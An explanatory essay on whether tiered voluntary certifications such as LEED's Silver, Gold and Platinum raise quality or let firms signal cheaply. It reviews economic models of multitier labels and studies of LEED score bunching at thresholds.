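# Do tiered voluntary certifications raise safety standards or let firms signal cheaply?

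## What is a tiered voluntary certification, and how would we know that it works?

A tiered voluntary certification awards ranked grades, such as Silver, Gold and Platinum, to applicants that choose to take part and meet published requirements. The grade may apply to a company, a product or a building. The most familiar example is probably LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a rating system for green buildings that the U.S. Green Building Council (USGBC) first released in 1998. Governments and industry bodies run similar schemes for cybersecurity, and the companies that build the most advanced AI models have published safety commitments with graded levels.

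People who design tiered certifications hope that each tier will give firms a reason to aim for the next. Sceptics expect firms to choose the cheapest tier that carries a usable label and stay there. Many firms will be certified in either case, so we need evidence other than the number of certificates to decide between the two views.

### A hidden quality, a standard, an assessor and a label

Certification exists because buyers cannot see everything they pay for. Someone renting an office can judge the lobby and the view, but not the insulation or next winter's heating bill. The owner knows more, but has an incentive to exaggerate the building's quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews a large body of economic research on why sellers do not reveal what they know and whether certifiers report accurately.

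A scheme turns the hidden quality into a standard, meaning a list of requirements. An assessor checks the applicant against the list, and a label gives the result in a word or two. For the applicant, getting certified is a form of signalling, which means taking a visible, costly step to show a quality that buyers cannot observe directly. Buyers learn nothing from the label if a careless firm can get it as cheaply as a careful one.

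LEED's fees are a small part of the cost of getting certified. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang, in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, put registration at roughly $450 to $600 and the certification fee at $2,500. Costs other than construction and materials come to about $30,000 for a 50,000-square-foot building. The work ranges from cheap improvements, such as bicycle racks, to expensive ones, such as cleaning up contaminated land.

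USGBC's *LEED 2009 for New Construction and Major Renovations Rating System* (2008) sets out the steps for certification. A project team registers with the Green Building Certification Institute, a separately incorporated body founded with USGBC's support. The building must meet every prerequisite and can then earn up to 100 points, plus 10 bonus points. It needs 40 points to be rated Certified, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum.

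Each of those four grades is a tier, or level, meaning one of several ranked grades that a single scheme awards. A threshold is the score or requirement that an applicant must meet to enter a tier. Thresholds are conventions. *In the LEED* (Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan, 2020) draws on conversations with people in the industry and concludes that LEED's thresholds do not match any natural break in building technology. A building with 59 points may be nearly identical to one with 60, but the first is rated Silver and the second Gold.

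USGBC launched the current version, LEED v5, in April 2025 (Verdinez, *USGBC Releases LEED v5 for Greater Impact*, 2025). The late draft kept the cut-offs of 40, 50, 60 and 80 points, according to the design magazine Metropolis (*Will the New Version of LEED Be Better?*, 2024). Platinum has become harder to earn, though. Architects who spoke to the American Institute of Architects (AIA) describe further conditions on top of the 80 points.

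Many certification schemes have only one level. A building or refrigerator, for example, either has the US government's ENERGY STAR label or does not. Seafood has both single-level and tiered schemes. The Marine Stewardship Council either certifies a catch as sustainable or leaves it uncertified, while the Environmental Defense Fund sorts fish into Best Choice, Good Alternative and Avoid. More levels give buyers more detailed information and give firms more targets to aim for, but each extra level also gives firms another place to stop. Economists have built formal models of when the benefits of extra levels outweigh this drawback.

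### Who checks, and what they check

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, uses "certification" only for a statement by a third party, which must be independent of the supplier of what is being assessed and have no interest in it as a user. A firm's own statement is called a declaration. Because the distinction depends on who controls the assessment, an outside consultant who audits a firm on its behalf and under its direction still counts as the first party.

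Everyday usage is looser, and some schemes award a badge based on a self-declaration, a firm's own statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside test. Third-party assessment means a check by a body independent of the firm, regardless of who pays for it. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in a set of slides, though, that even the independent assessor has a financial interest in the assessment.

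It also matters what the assessor looks at. LEED awards points for features and plans, and very different things can earn the same number of points. Under the 2009 rules, a new building earns six points for being within half a mile's walk of a rail station, and six for having simulated energy costs 22% below those of a reference design. Up to 19 points can come from this kind of simulation, which is done before anyone occupies the building. Metropolis observes that LEED has never required much on-site checking or post-occupancy monitoring of new buildings, and has relied on rigorous paperwork as proof.

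A Gold plaque records what a team designed, built and documented, while measured performance means results in use, such as the energy a building consumes or the breaches a company suffers. Good scores may correlate with good results, but this has to be checked in each field.

Checks can also lapse. ISO and IEC call the repeated assessment that keeps a certificate valid "surveillance", and cancelling a certificate "withdrawal". Rysman and colleagues point out that a LEED building keeps its level even when USGBC later tightens the rules so far that the building would no longer qualify for it.

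### Four things that can happen when a scheme appears

Imagine a city where LEED has just arrived and several developers have plans on the drawing board. The scores below are invented.

1. Firms improve. A developer whose plans would have scored 45 pays for better glazing and more efficient cooling, and reaches 50, because tenants ask for Silver.
2. Firms that were already good collect the label. Another developer was going to build to 62 points anyway, sends in the documents and receives Gold. The building is exactly what it would have been.
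3. Firms stop at a threshold. A third developer would have built to 68, learns that nothing above 60 earns a better label until 80, and trims the design to 60.
4. Firms obtain the label without changing. A fourth has a building worth 47 points, writes up a few items generously and comes out with Silver.

The developer with 62 points is an example of selection, in which certified firms differ from others because of who joined rather than because the scheme changed them. Selection usually makes a scheme look more effective than it is, since good firms find its requirements easy to meet. It can also make a scheme look less effective. In adverse selection, firms with worse hidden quality are more likely to seek the certificate, perhaps because they have more to hide or more critics to satisfy.

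Trimming a building from 68 points to 60 can be detected as bunching, an unusually large number of participants scoring at or just above a threshold. The generous write-up of the 47-point building is symbolic adoption, which means obtaining a certificate with little or no change in practice. The developer at 62 points also changed nothing, but a tenant who trusts that building's Gold label gets a Gold building, while one who trusts the label on the 47-point building gets less than it implies.

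All four can happen at once in one scheme, and even in one firm. The developer who went from 45 to 50, for example, both improved and stopped at a threshold. So the useful question is how much of each a scheme produces.

### What evidence would tell them apart

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones is, on its own, a poor test of whether a certification works. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison for a single-level voluntary workplace-safety certificate, using a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms reported somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but those differences could be due to chance. They reported more fatal accidents, 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05 in uncertified firms, and that difference was statistically significant.

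The study found that certification was more common in sectors with worse accident records, which it describes as negative selection. It suggests that a firm with a bad record faces more pressure to show that it takes safety seriously, whatever its results. Data from a single point in time cannot separate the effect of certification from differences in which firms seek it, so this correlation does not show that certification causes accidents.

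Data from before and after certification make it much easier to judge whether a scheme works. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied the same certificate in the United States, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and official injury data for individual workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked equally likely to certify, then compared the changes in the two groups. Suppose injuries fall from ten a year to seven at certified sites and from ten to nine at their matches. The scheme is credited with a reduction of two injuries a year, not three, because injuries would have fallen by one anyway.

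They found both selection and improvement with this method. The American sites that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable sites, and certification then cut total injury and illness cases by a further 20%. The two studies can both be right, since dangerous industries may certify more often than safe ones while the safer sites within each industry come forward first. The American design is much stronger for judging effects, but researchers can match sites only on what the records contain. For example, if a site hired a keen new safety manager who then applied for the certificate, the manager's improvements would look like effects of the certificate.

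The comparison group can change too. When good firms leave the uncertified pool, the average quality of that pool drops, an effect that Creane, Jeitschko and Sim include in their economic analysis of certification. Suppose four buildings score 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, for an average of 55. If the best one certifies, the average of the rest is 50. The certified building now scores 20 points above the uncertified average, even though no building has changed.

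When a scheme publishes scores, researchers can look at how they cluster around the thresholds for each label. Flowers and colleagues exclude the LEED scores within a point or two of each threshold and fit a smooth curve through the rest. They count how many more buildings score at the threshold than the curve predicts. They treat this excess as a rough measure of symbolic adoption, reasoning that an owner gains most from exaggerating when one more point brings a better label.

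Rysman and colleagues, however, interpret the same kind of pile-up as a sign that points are expensive, so owners buy just enough of them. A developer who does honest extra work to get from 57 to 60 adds to the pile-up, and so does one who cuts back from 68. Bunching is good evidence that firms care about the label and aim for the threshold, but it doesn't show whether they raised or lowered their scores to reach it, or whether the points reflect real improvements. Flowers and colleagues themselves warn against taking their percentages literally and put more weight on differences between periods and types of building. The data also leave out buildings that never earned a certificate, because USGBC doesn't publish their scores.

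Measuring performance in use is the best check on symbolic adoption, in which a firm earns a certificate without changing much in practice. If Gold-certified buildings use as much energy as similar uncertified buildings, their energy points reflect little real saving, however well documented. But meter readings alone cannot show whether certification made a building more efficient or the building would have been efficient anyway. A convincing study combines measured results with a comparison group and data from before certification.

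Schemes most often advertise their size instead of any of these measures. Slides by Jernigan give USGBC's own count at the start of 2025 as more than 123,000 LEED projects and 15.2 billion square feet. Each of the four developers above would add one to the project count. A shift towards higher tiers is only slightly more informative. Among new buildings under one family of LEED versions, Gold's share rose from 23% in 2004 to 45% in 2016, but Flowers and colleagues call it naïve to read this as proof of a race to the top. Green technology became cheaper and more familiar over those years, which would have raised scores with or without the label, and owners may also have become better at claiming points.

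### What "raising standards" can mean

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether a scheme had worked, because "raising standards" has at least three meanings. It may mean raising the average level of safety across all firms, the level at the least safe firm, or the level at the safest firm.

A certification can raise the minimum standard while lowering the average. Suppose three buildings would have scored 35, 55 and 75 without a scheme, and a new scheme has a single threshold of 50. The owner of the weakest building improves it to reach the threshold, and the other two owners cut back to it. The minimum rises by 15 points, but the top score falls by 25 and the average falls from 55 to 50. Rysman and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they simulated LEED with two tiers instead of four. Some buildings in the lower tiers did more, but total investment in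 earning points fell.

Which meaning matters depends on the harm. For carbon emissions, the total matters, and therefore the average, because a tonne saved in a mediocre building counts as much as a tonne saved in an excellent one. The minimum matters more when one weakness can hurt everybody, as when an intruder gets into a network through its least secure device. The best performer matters when others are likely to copy it.

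A voluntary scheme can have difficulty raising the minimum standard in a market because the worst firms can stay out. The scheme's owner may raise the entry threshold and truthfully report that the weakest certified firm is better than before, even though the weakest firm in the market has not changed. A higher threshold may even drive out firms near the bottom of the scheme, which then have less reason to maintain their safety practices.

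## When should extra tiers raise quality, and when should they lower it?

Adding a second tier lets firms choose between two labels or none. A firm that would have worked to earn the upper label may settle for the lower one, while a firm that would have stayed out may join. In economists' models of these responses, the effect on quality depends mostly on how much firms' costs differ, how buyers react to the labels and what the scheme's owner wants.

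### Why costs have to differ

All of this work rests on a condition that Spence (1973) worked out for employers and job applicants in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers can see an applicant's diploma but not how productive the applicant will be. A diploma distinguishes applicants only if the productive ones can earn it with less money, time or effort. If it were equally demanding for everyone, all applicants would weigh the same demands against the same wage and make the same choice.

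Spence's example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit of value and the other 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group half that. Since the extra pay is 1, the less productive group won't meet a requirement above 1 unit, but the more productive group will meet any requirement below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. Both groups would meet a requirement of 0.8, and neither would meet one of 2.5.

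Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. Raising the education requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 makes the better applicants spend more, but the employer learns nothing new. A label can therefore inform buyers without improving anything. If every firm instead upgrades its product to get a label, all of the products improve, even though buyers can't use the label to choose among those firms.

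### Three firms and two labels

In this invented example, three firms each start at 30 points. Each extra point costs firm A 0.5, firm B 0.95 and firm C 1.1. A label that requires 60 points is worth 30 to any firm that holds it, and a label that requires 40 points is worth 12. Each firm chooses the available label with the largest gain after costs, or stays at 30 points if no available label would leave it a gain.

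| Firm | Gain from the 60-point label | Gain from the 40-point label | Score with only the 60-point label | Score with only the 40-point label | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 − 15 = 15 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 30 − 28.5 = 1.5 | 12 − 9.5 = 2.5 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 30 − 33 = −3 | 12 − 11 = 1 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | | | 50 | 40 | 46.7 |

Suppose the scheme begins with the 40-point label and adds the 60-point one above it. Firm A rises to 60, the other two firms stay at 40, and the average rises from 40 to 46.7. If the scheme instead begins with the 60-point label and adds the 40-point one below it, firm C joins, which raises the minimum from 30 to 40, but firm B drops from 60 to 40 and the average falls from 50 to 46.7. Both cases end with the same two tiers and the same three scores, so whether the extra tier raises or lowers the average depends on which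 tier was there first.

Firm B could profit from the 60-point label and would earn that label if it were the only one offered. It chooses the easier label only because that one is slightly more profitable.

Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, give the general rule. A firm chooses the stricter of two labels if its cost per point of improvement is less than the extra price divided by the extra points required. The 60-point label is worth 18 more than the 40-point label and takes 20 more points, so the cut-off is 0.9 per point, and firm B's cost of 0.95 is slightly too high. Without the 40-point label, firm B would compare 30 of value with 30 points of work, so the cut-off would be 1 and it would choose the 60-point label.

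A lower tier can also raise the average if it lifts enough firms. In the same example, adding the 40-point label lowers firms with costs between 0.9 and 1 by 20 points each and raises firms with costs between 1 and 1.2 by 10 points each. The average therefore rises only if the second group is more than twice as large as the first. With three firms like C for every firm like B, the lower tier would raise both the minimum and the average. Real markets may well resemble this case, since total investment fell when Rysman and colleagues simulated LEED with two tiers instead of four.

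An upper tier looks safer on this arithmetic because it cannot lead any firm to lower its quality as long as the lower label keeps its value, but that condition matters a good deal.

### What the scheme's owner wants

Fischer and Lyon (2019), in *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition*, compare how two kinds of sponsor choose the number of tiers in a scheme. An environmental NGO (non-governmental organisation) wants to maximise environmental improvement, while an industry association wants to maximise its members' total profit. Both prefer several tiers when many producers have high costs and when costs differ widely between firms. They prefer a single tier when many producers have low costs or costs are similar.

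Their 2016 working paper shows the reasoning. It assumes that there are many small firms, some able to improve cheaply and others only at high cost, and that doubling the strictness of a standard quadruples the cost of meeting it. All buyers prefer greener products but differ in what they will pay, and they can't judge greenness without a label, which is always accurate. Supply and demand set prices, so the value of a label is no longer fixed as it was for firms A, B and C. A stricter lower tier reduces the price of upper-tier products because lower-tier products become a better substitute.

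If an NGO with no rival offers only a strict standard, it can raise it until low-cost firms barely break even. Once it adds a lower tier, those firms could make a comfortable profit there, so the NGO has to relax the upper standard to keep them in it. In this model, each point on the lower standard lowers by one point the strictest upper standard that low-cost firms will accept.

Suppose low-cost firms would accept a standard of 80 if it were the only one, and high-cost firms can manage 20. An NGO that wants both tiers must set them at 60 and 20. With two low-cost firms and three high-cost ones, the strict standard alone yields 2 × 80 = 160 units of improvement, while the two tiers yield 2 × 60 + 3 × 20 = 180. With three low-cost firms and two high-cost ones, the strict standard alone yields 240 and the two tiers yield 220. With these numbers, adding the lower tier raises total improvement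 only when high-cost firms outnumber low-cost ones.

The gap in costs also matters. If the high-cost firms could manage 50, the upper tier would have to drop to 30, below the lower tier. Two tiers would then make no sense, and a single standard of 50 for all firms would yield 250, more than the strict standard does with either mix of firms.

In the working paper, an industry association never wants all firms on the same standard, because firms that sell different grades compete less on price. It also keeps the lower tier weaker than high-cost firms would like, to protect the price of the upper tier. It therefore chooses several tiers in more situations than an NGO does. When firms' costs are close together, the association's top tier can be stricter than the NGO's, because a strict top tier keeps high-cost firms out. In the 2019 article, the NGO's standards are best for society under certain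 conditions, but the association's never are.

Li and van 't Veld (2015), in *Green, greener, greenest*, reach quite different conclusions about the same sponsors. They find that an industry sponsor is indifferent to whether its scheme has grades. An environmental group gains from grading only if buyers' taste for green products is skewed in a specific way. A government's choice depends on how the private benefits to buyers compare with the public benefits.

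Li and van 't Veld assume that every firm has the same cost of making a green product, as the 2016 working paper points out, and the disagreement comes largely from this assumption. Firms then earn the same whichever label they carry, so their association doesn't care. Grading can then help only by matching products to different kinds of buyers. Fischer and Lyon's firms differ in cost, so their sponsors also use tiers to get different amounts of effort from different firms. Identical costs seem hard to defend for most things people certify, such as old and new buildings or large and small companies. But Li and van 't Veld are surely right that a tier needs buyers who will pay for it.

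### When sponsors compete

A successful scheme tends to attract rivals. LEED competes with Green Globes, an industry-led label marketed as faster and cheaper to obtain. In forestry, a coalition of NGOs founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and an American trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year later. Each forestry label has a single level, so buyers choose between a strict label from one sponsor and a more flexible label from another.

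Two single-level labels of this kind can help the environment either more or less than the NGO's label alone. In the 2016 working paper, they help more only when costs differ widely and high-cost firms outnumber low-cost ones, which is when a second standard for the high-cost firms is most useful.

If each sponsor can offer several tiers, the result is worse. The model then has one stable outcome, in which both sponsors offer the same two tiers, each set at the level most profitable for one group of firms. The NGO can't hold the low-cost firms to a stricter upper tier, because the association will always offer them the profitable one. The NGO does raise the lower tier above the level the association would choose alone, but the environment still does worse than it would under the NGO alone.

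The loss can be large. In this model, the most profitable standard is half the one at which firms break even. In the example with two low-cost and three high-cost firms, competition would lead to tiers of 40 and 10, for a total improvement of 2 × 40 + 3 × 10 = 110, compared with 180 under the NGO alone.

Fischer and Lyon concede that this result is counterintuitive, since NGOs seem to set tougher standards than industry wants. Most ecolabels also have only one level, which the model doesn't predict under competition. They suggest several explanations, including that shoppers can't cope with many grades, that tiers are costly to run and that these markets haven't settled yet. They also cite research on American forestry that found both the FSC and the SFI had become stricter over time. The prediction that competition lowers standards is therefore a good reason to check how rivals affect a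 scheme, but it is not yet safe to assume.

### Suspicion of the lower tier

Buyers may suspect that a seller with a lower-tier label tried for a higher one and failed. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) builds a model around this suspicion. Sellers don't know how good their own products are. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, and a lenient one passes all but the very worst. The certifiers are separate organisations, unlike the levels of one scheme, and academic journals are the main example. A seller can go straight to the lenient certifier, or try the strict one first and fall back on the lenient one after a delay. The certifiers keep rejections secret because sellers, who are their customers, want them to.

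Suppose there are 100 sellers with acceptable products, half of them high-quality. If all 100 go straight to the lenient certifier, half of the products it labels are high-quality. If 50 sellers try the strict certifier first, about 25 of them pass and never need the lenient label. The lenient certifier then labels 75 products, of which only 25 are high-quality, so the share falls to a third. If everyone tries the strict certifier first, the share is zero. Each seller that tries the strict certifier first makes the lenient label a weaker sign of quality, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

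This kind of stigma can undo the effect of a lower tier. In the earlier example with both labels on offer, suppose suspicion reduces the value of the 40-point label from 12 to 10.5. Firm B now gains only 1 from it, against 1.5 from the 60-point label, so it returns to 60. Firm C would lose money on the 40-point label, so it returns to 30. The average is 50 again and the minimum is 30, as if the lower tier did not exist. An upper tier can do harm in the same way, because the weakest firms may leave the scheme if introducing Gold makes Silver look like a failure.

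Farhi and colleagues also let sellers work on their products before applying. Effort raises a seller's chance of passing the strict certifier. A seller that goes straight to the lenient certifier gets the same label either way, so it makes the minimum effort. Quality is therefore higher when sellers try the strict certifier first. A rule forcing certifiers to publish rejections can lower quality, because some sellers will stop risking rejection. Such a rule never hurts sellers as a group, and whether it helps buyers depends on the market.

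A certifier that reports a full grade avoids much of this trouble, because the seller applies once and the product gets the grade it deserves. A points scheme such as LEED works roughly this way. Farhi and colleagues find that sellers choose graded certification when it is cheap, when they are in a hurry and when they don't mind buyers learning exactly how good the product is.

An extra tier may also make the top tier more attractive. Ansink and Klapwijk (2026), in *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels*, asked people to choose between trash bags that carried either a two-tier or a three-tier environmental label. Adding a middle tier made people more likely to choose the top tier. If the 40-point label had the same effect and raised the value of the 60-point label from 30 to 32, firm B would gain 3.5 by staying at 60 and only 2.5 by dropping to 40. The scores would then be 60, 60 and 40.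 Their average, 53.3, is the highest of any arrangement here, and none has a higher minimum.

That result comes from one experiment on one cheap product, and no firms took part. According to the paper, a new threshold can also lead some buyers to pay more for a small difference than it is worth. Products with greenness scores of 0.18 and 0.22 are nearly identical, but a threshold at 0.20 puts them in different tiers. The problem gets worse if firms aim for the new threshold without making their products much greener.

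### Labels of unknown strictness

Buyers often don't know what each label requires, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. In *Label Confusion*, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) examine what happens when a shopper has to judge a product and its label at the same time. A Low Emission Vehicle label is believable on a small hybrid, but on a large SUV it mostly suggests that the test is easy. They call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join any club that would accept him.

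Firms have less incentive to get certified when buyers don't know the standard. If quality and the standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, buyers who know the standard expect an average quality of 0.75 from a labelled product and 0.25 from an unlabelled one. Buyers who don't know it expect 0.67 and 0.33, so the reward for having the label shrinks from 0.5 to 0.33. This hurts firms with good products and bad reputations most, though they have the most to prove.

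Adding labels makes each one less informative when nobody knows which are demanding, because a label then shows only that the product passed the easiest of them. If standards are drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1, a single label's standard averages 0.5, while the easiest of nine averages 0.1. As the number of labels grows, they eventually convey nothing, but well-regarded firms may still pay for one because not having it would look bad.

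Harbaugh and colleagues suggest ranked labels from a single certifier, such as LEED's, as one remedy. A buyer who doesn't know what Gold requires still knows that it requires more than Silver. This is probably the best argument for tiers in consumer markets, where few people will read the rules. However, the model takes each product's quality as given, so the argument covers only what buyers learn, not whether tiers change quality. The argument also matters less for expert buyers, who have good reason to find out what a label means.

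### Certifiers that gain by revealing little

Some certifiers just want to earn fees. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Buyers assume the worst about a firm without the certificate, so firms will pay a lot to get one. The certifier collects most when nearly every firm can pass, so it charges a high fee for an easy test, and buyers learn almost nothing. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Fischer and Lyon's result seems to be the opposite because their labels are accurate from the start and the sponsors compete over how strict to be, while Lizzeri's certifiers compete over how much to disclose.

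Fischer and Lyon doubt that the fee-maximising certifier describes ecolabels well, because many ecolabels come from non-profit bodies that are close to bankruptcy. It fits better where commercial auditors issue the certificates, and there it matters who pays the auditor. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* lets the seller choose the product's quality and finds that even a self-interested certifier's presence raises it, though not to the level it would reach if buyers could see everything.

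Tiers reveal more than a pass but less than a score, and voluntary schemes tend not to publish scores. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary ENERGY STAR label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the US government's compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the actual energy use.

### What would have to be true, and how to check

In these models, extra tiers raise quality only if buyers pay more for each step up, firms' costs differ, and certificates reliably indicate quality. Theorists mostly assume that certificates are reliable. Fischer and Lyon leave certification errors to future work, Farhi and colleagues let certifiers commit to honest reporting, and in *Label Confusion* no firm can display a label it hasn't earned. None of the three papers explains much about symbolic adoption. If firms can earn points with paperwork, the models may still correctly predict which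 label each firm will hold, but not the firm's quality.

The models make testable predictions. Firms should cluster at thresholds, and those with the lowest costs should be in the highest tiers. A tier should stay nearly empty if its label is worth little more than the one below. For example, if tenants pay about the same rent for Gold as for Silver, builders who care only about rent should stop at Silver.

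A change in the number of tiers is the most useful event to study. When a scheme adds a lower tier, newcomers should join at that tier, while some firms that would have reached the upper tier settle for the lower one. Researchers would need to count both groups, because a rise in total certificates shows only the first. When a scheme adds an upper tier, researchers would need to check whether the lower label loses value and its weakest holders leave.

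The entry of a rival scheme is the other good test. If Fischer and Lyon are right, an NGO's top tier should become easier to earn, or at least stop getting harder, once an industry scheme with several tiers appears. Researchers would have to compare the tier's requirements before and after, since a sponsor can change what a firm must do to earn Gold without changing the name.

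## Do builders do more to reach LEED Silver, Gold or Platinum?

Builders aim for LEED's thresholds, as the models predict, but it is much harder to tell whether this makes their buildings greener. Some buildings almost certainly score a point or two higher because of the labels, but nobody has shown how many, and some owners probably stop earlier than they would have without the labels. New buildings now reach higher levels than they did in 2004, but cheaper technology and laws that require certification may explain much of the rise.

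### Crowded at 39 points, nearly empty at 38

Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, studied 5,238 new buildings certified under LEED versions 2.0 to 2.2. A building could earn up to 69 points under those versions. It needed 26 to be rated Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

Only 48 buildings scored 38 points, but 523 scored 39, the minimum for Gold. The number of buildings also jumps from 66 to 494 at the Silver threshold and from 1 to 65 at the Platinum threshold. The 39th point should cut a building's running costs by about as much as the 38th, so the jump must come from the label. There is no similar jump at 43 points, where the label doesn't change.

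USGBC's review process lets owners aim for a score this precisely. The project's LEED manager submits documents for each credit after the design phase and again after construction. USGBC turns down many credits at first, and the team can send more evidence, appeal or withdraw the credit. So teams that want a particular level often plan for a few spare points, which would explain why nearly as many projects score 40 points as 39.

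Matisoff and colleagues estimated how many buildings scored higher because of the labels. They compared the actual scores with a smooth curve fitted without the scores nearest each threshold, as Flowers and colleagues did later, and scaled the curve to the sample's 5,238 buildings. Across all levels, the lowest qualifying scores had 798 more buildings than the curve predicted, and the second-lowest had 215 more. These extra buildings make up about 19% of the sample. Matisoff and colleagues conclude that 15 to 20% of the buildings scored higher than they would have without the labels, and that the labels added at least 1,570 to 4,190 points in total, or an average of 0.3 to 0.8 points per building.

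These counts come from a curve that leaves out one score at each end of every level. The paper says that leaving out two probably gives a better estimate, and its table for that version lists 942 and 473 extra buildings, or 27% of the sample. This small change in method moves the estimate by eight percentage points.

### Did they climb to 39 or stop there?

Suppose that, without labels, a city would have ten buildings at each score from 37 to 41. If the owners at 37 and 38 raise their scores to 39 to earn Gold, 30 buildings end up at 39 and the average rises from 39 to 39.6. If the owners at 40 and 41 cut back to 39 instead, the same number end up at 39, but the average falls to 38.4. The gap left by the buildings that moved is below 39 in the first case and above it in the second.

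The same test works on the real scores. In the version that leaves out two scores, 590 more buildings than predicted scored 39 or 40, while 209 fewer scored 36 to 38 and 911 fewer scored 41 to 51. The gap just below Gold is much too small to account for the pile-up. Some of the 911 missing buildings may have climbed to Platinum, but only 81 more than predicted scored 52 or 53, which leaves at least 830 unexplained.

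Taken literally, the curve suggests that more owners stopped early than added points to reach a higher level. It also implies that the average building would have scored 38.8 points without labels, compared with its actual 37.0. Even the curve that leaves out only one score implies an average of 37.8 without labels. Both curves contradict the paper's conclusion that the labels added points overall.

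This is a reason to distrust the curve, not to conclude that LEED made buildings worse. The wider version leaves out the scores that 2,802 of the 5,238 buildings received. Scaling up the remaining 2,436 puts most of the omitted buildings in the middle of each level. As a result, the curve predicts 383 buildings at 42 points, where there were 258. The curve also isn't smooth, since it dips to 147 buildings at the Gold threshold before rising again. Leaving out one score instead of two cuts the shortfall at 41 to 51 points from 911 buildings to 463.

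A better curve would not fully solve the problem, because the labels may have affected every score. An owner who earned 43 points might have stopped at 30 without Gold to aim for, or might have gone on to 47. Researchers can't tell which from the final scores of certified buildings, so they would need other data, such as the points each team expected before it chose a level.

Very few buildings score 38, one point below Gold, which is still good evidence that some owners did more. A team that has 38 points and wants Gold will usually find one more. But some owners who couldn't reach Gold may have cut back towards 33, the minimum for Silver. Even if all 209 buildings missing from scores of 36 to 38 rose to Gold, they would be only 4% of the sample, and each would have gained one to three points.

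Grades can improve standards even when many participants score just enough to reach a threshold. Corbett and Muthulingam, who also studied LEED, cite research on hygiene grades for restaurants in Los Angeles County, where some of the grading was compulsory. The grades improved hygiene, even though many restaurants scored exactly the minimum for their letter grade.

### Choosing the level first

Corbett and Muthulingam (2007), in *Adoption of Voluntary Environmental Standards*, asked how owners decide on a LEED score. They compared the scores of all 442 buildings certified under LEED 2.0 or 2.1 for new construction by September 2006 with the scores that several kinds of owner would choose.

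Building scores spiked at each LEED threshold (26, 33, 39 and 52 points), with 57 buildings at 33 points and only 3 at 32, but many buildings also scored somewhere in between. Owners who cared only about the label would all have stopped exactly at a threshold, while scores would have formed a single hump if owners had cared only about lower bills or the environment. The model that best matched the scores was one in which owners choose a level first and then add any further points that are worth having for their own sake. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

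Most owners in the larger sample exceeded the minimum. About three-quarters of the Gold buildings that Matisoff and colleagues studied scored more than 39 points. Owners probably sought some of these extra points in case other credits were rejected, and some may have paid for themselves.

Aiming for a level can also lead builders to make poor choices about which points to earn. At a workshop that Corbett and Muthulingam held with people from the property industry, one participant worried that people were "making bad design decisions in order to get the LEED point". Another said their company used LEED to save money through better design. A building's total score doesn't show which approach its builders took, and whether the points save energy in use is a separate question.

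### Rivals' levels, and a LEED with only two

If owners choose a level first, their choice may depend on what their neighbours have. Genzyme's chief executive, Henri Termeer, wanted Platinum because "there's an enormous difference between being the best and not being the best". But a developer in a district full of Gold towers might decide that the remaining tenants would be happy with Silver.

Rysman and colleagues tested this on 6,834 American commercial buildings certified between 2000 and 2014. They divided the country into 625 local markets and compared each building's level with the average level of earlier buildings in the same market. Where all the earlier buildings had the lowest level, a typical new building had an 83% chance of beating the local average. Where the earlier buildings averaged Gold, the chance was 34%.

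Much of this difference would arise by chance, because a building that follows several with high certification levels is likely to have a lower one. The researchers therefore simulated owners who chose levels independently of one another. The simulated effect was about 70% as strong as the real one, and the researchers attribute the rest to owners choosing levels that their rivals had not chosen.

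This rivalry has a weak effect. It accounts for 16.5% of the small share of variation that the study's observed factors explain, which is only 0.6% of all the variation. Unmeasured differences between local markets account for 54%. Owners also choose higher levels where existing buildings have low ones and lower levels where they have high ones, so rivalry does not consistently push levels up.

The researchers then used their model to simulate a LEED with only two levels. The lower level was always Certified, and the upper was Silver, Gold or Platinum. They measured investment as the average level, on a scale from 1 for Certified to 4 for Platinum.

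| Levels on offer | Buildings that move up to the higher level | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| All four, as in reality | | 2.39 |
| Certified and Silver | 106 of 1,217 | 1.84 |
| Certified and Gold | 128 of 3,475 | 2.02 |
| Certified and Platinum | 153 of 6,317 | 1.29 |

With a single cutoff instead of several tiers, investment falls least when the cutoff is at Gold, which is demanding but within reach of many projects. USGBC usually sets the points gap between Gold and Platinum twice as wide as the others, but Gold remains the best cutoff even if Platinum counts as two steps instead of one.

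The fall in investment comes almost entirely from assuming that every building earns only the minimum points for its level. With the line at Gold, 2,258 Silver buildings would drop to Certified and 517 Platinum buildings would drop to Gold, a loss of 2,775 levels. The 128 buildings that move up would gain two levels each, or 256 in all. But if owners also add points they value for their own sake, many of the former Silver buildings would stay well above the minimum, and the loss would be smaller.

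Rysman and colleagues say that their estimates may not hold if LEED's rules change, and that the simulation may be better understood as showing how large the estimated effects are than as a forecast. Tenants might see the labels quite differently if there were only two. The researchers also had no data on the change's environmental effects.

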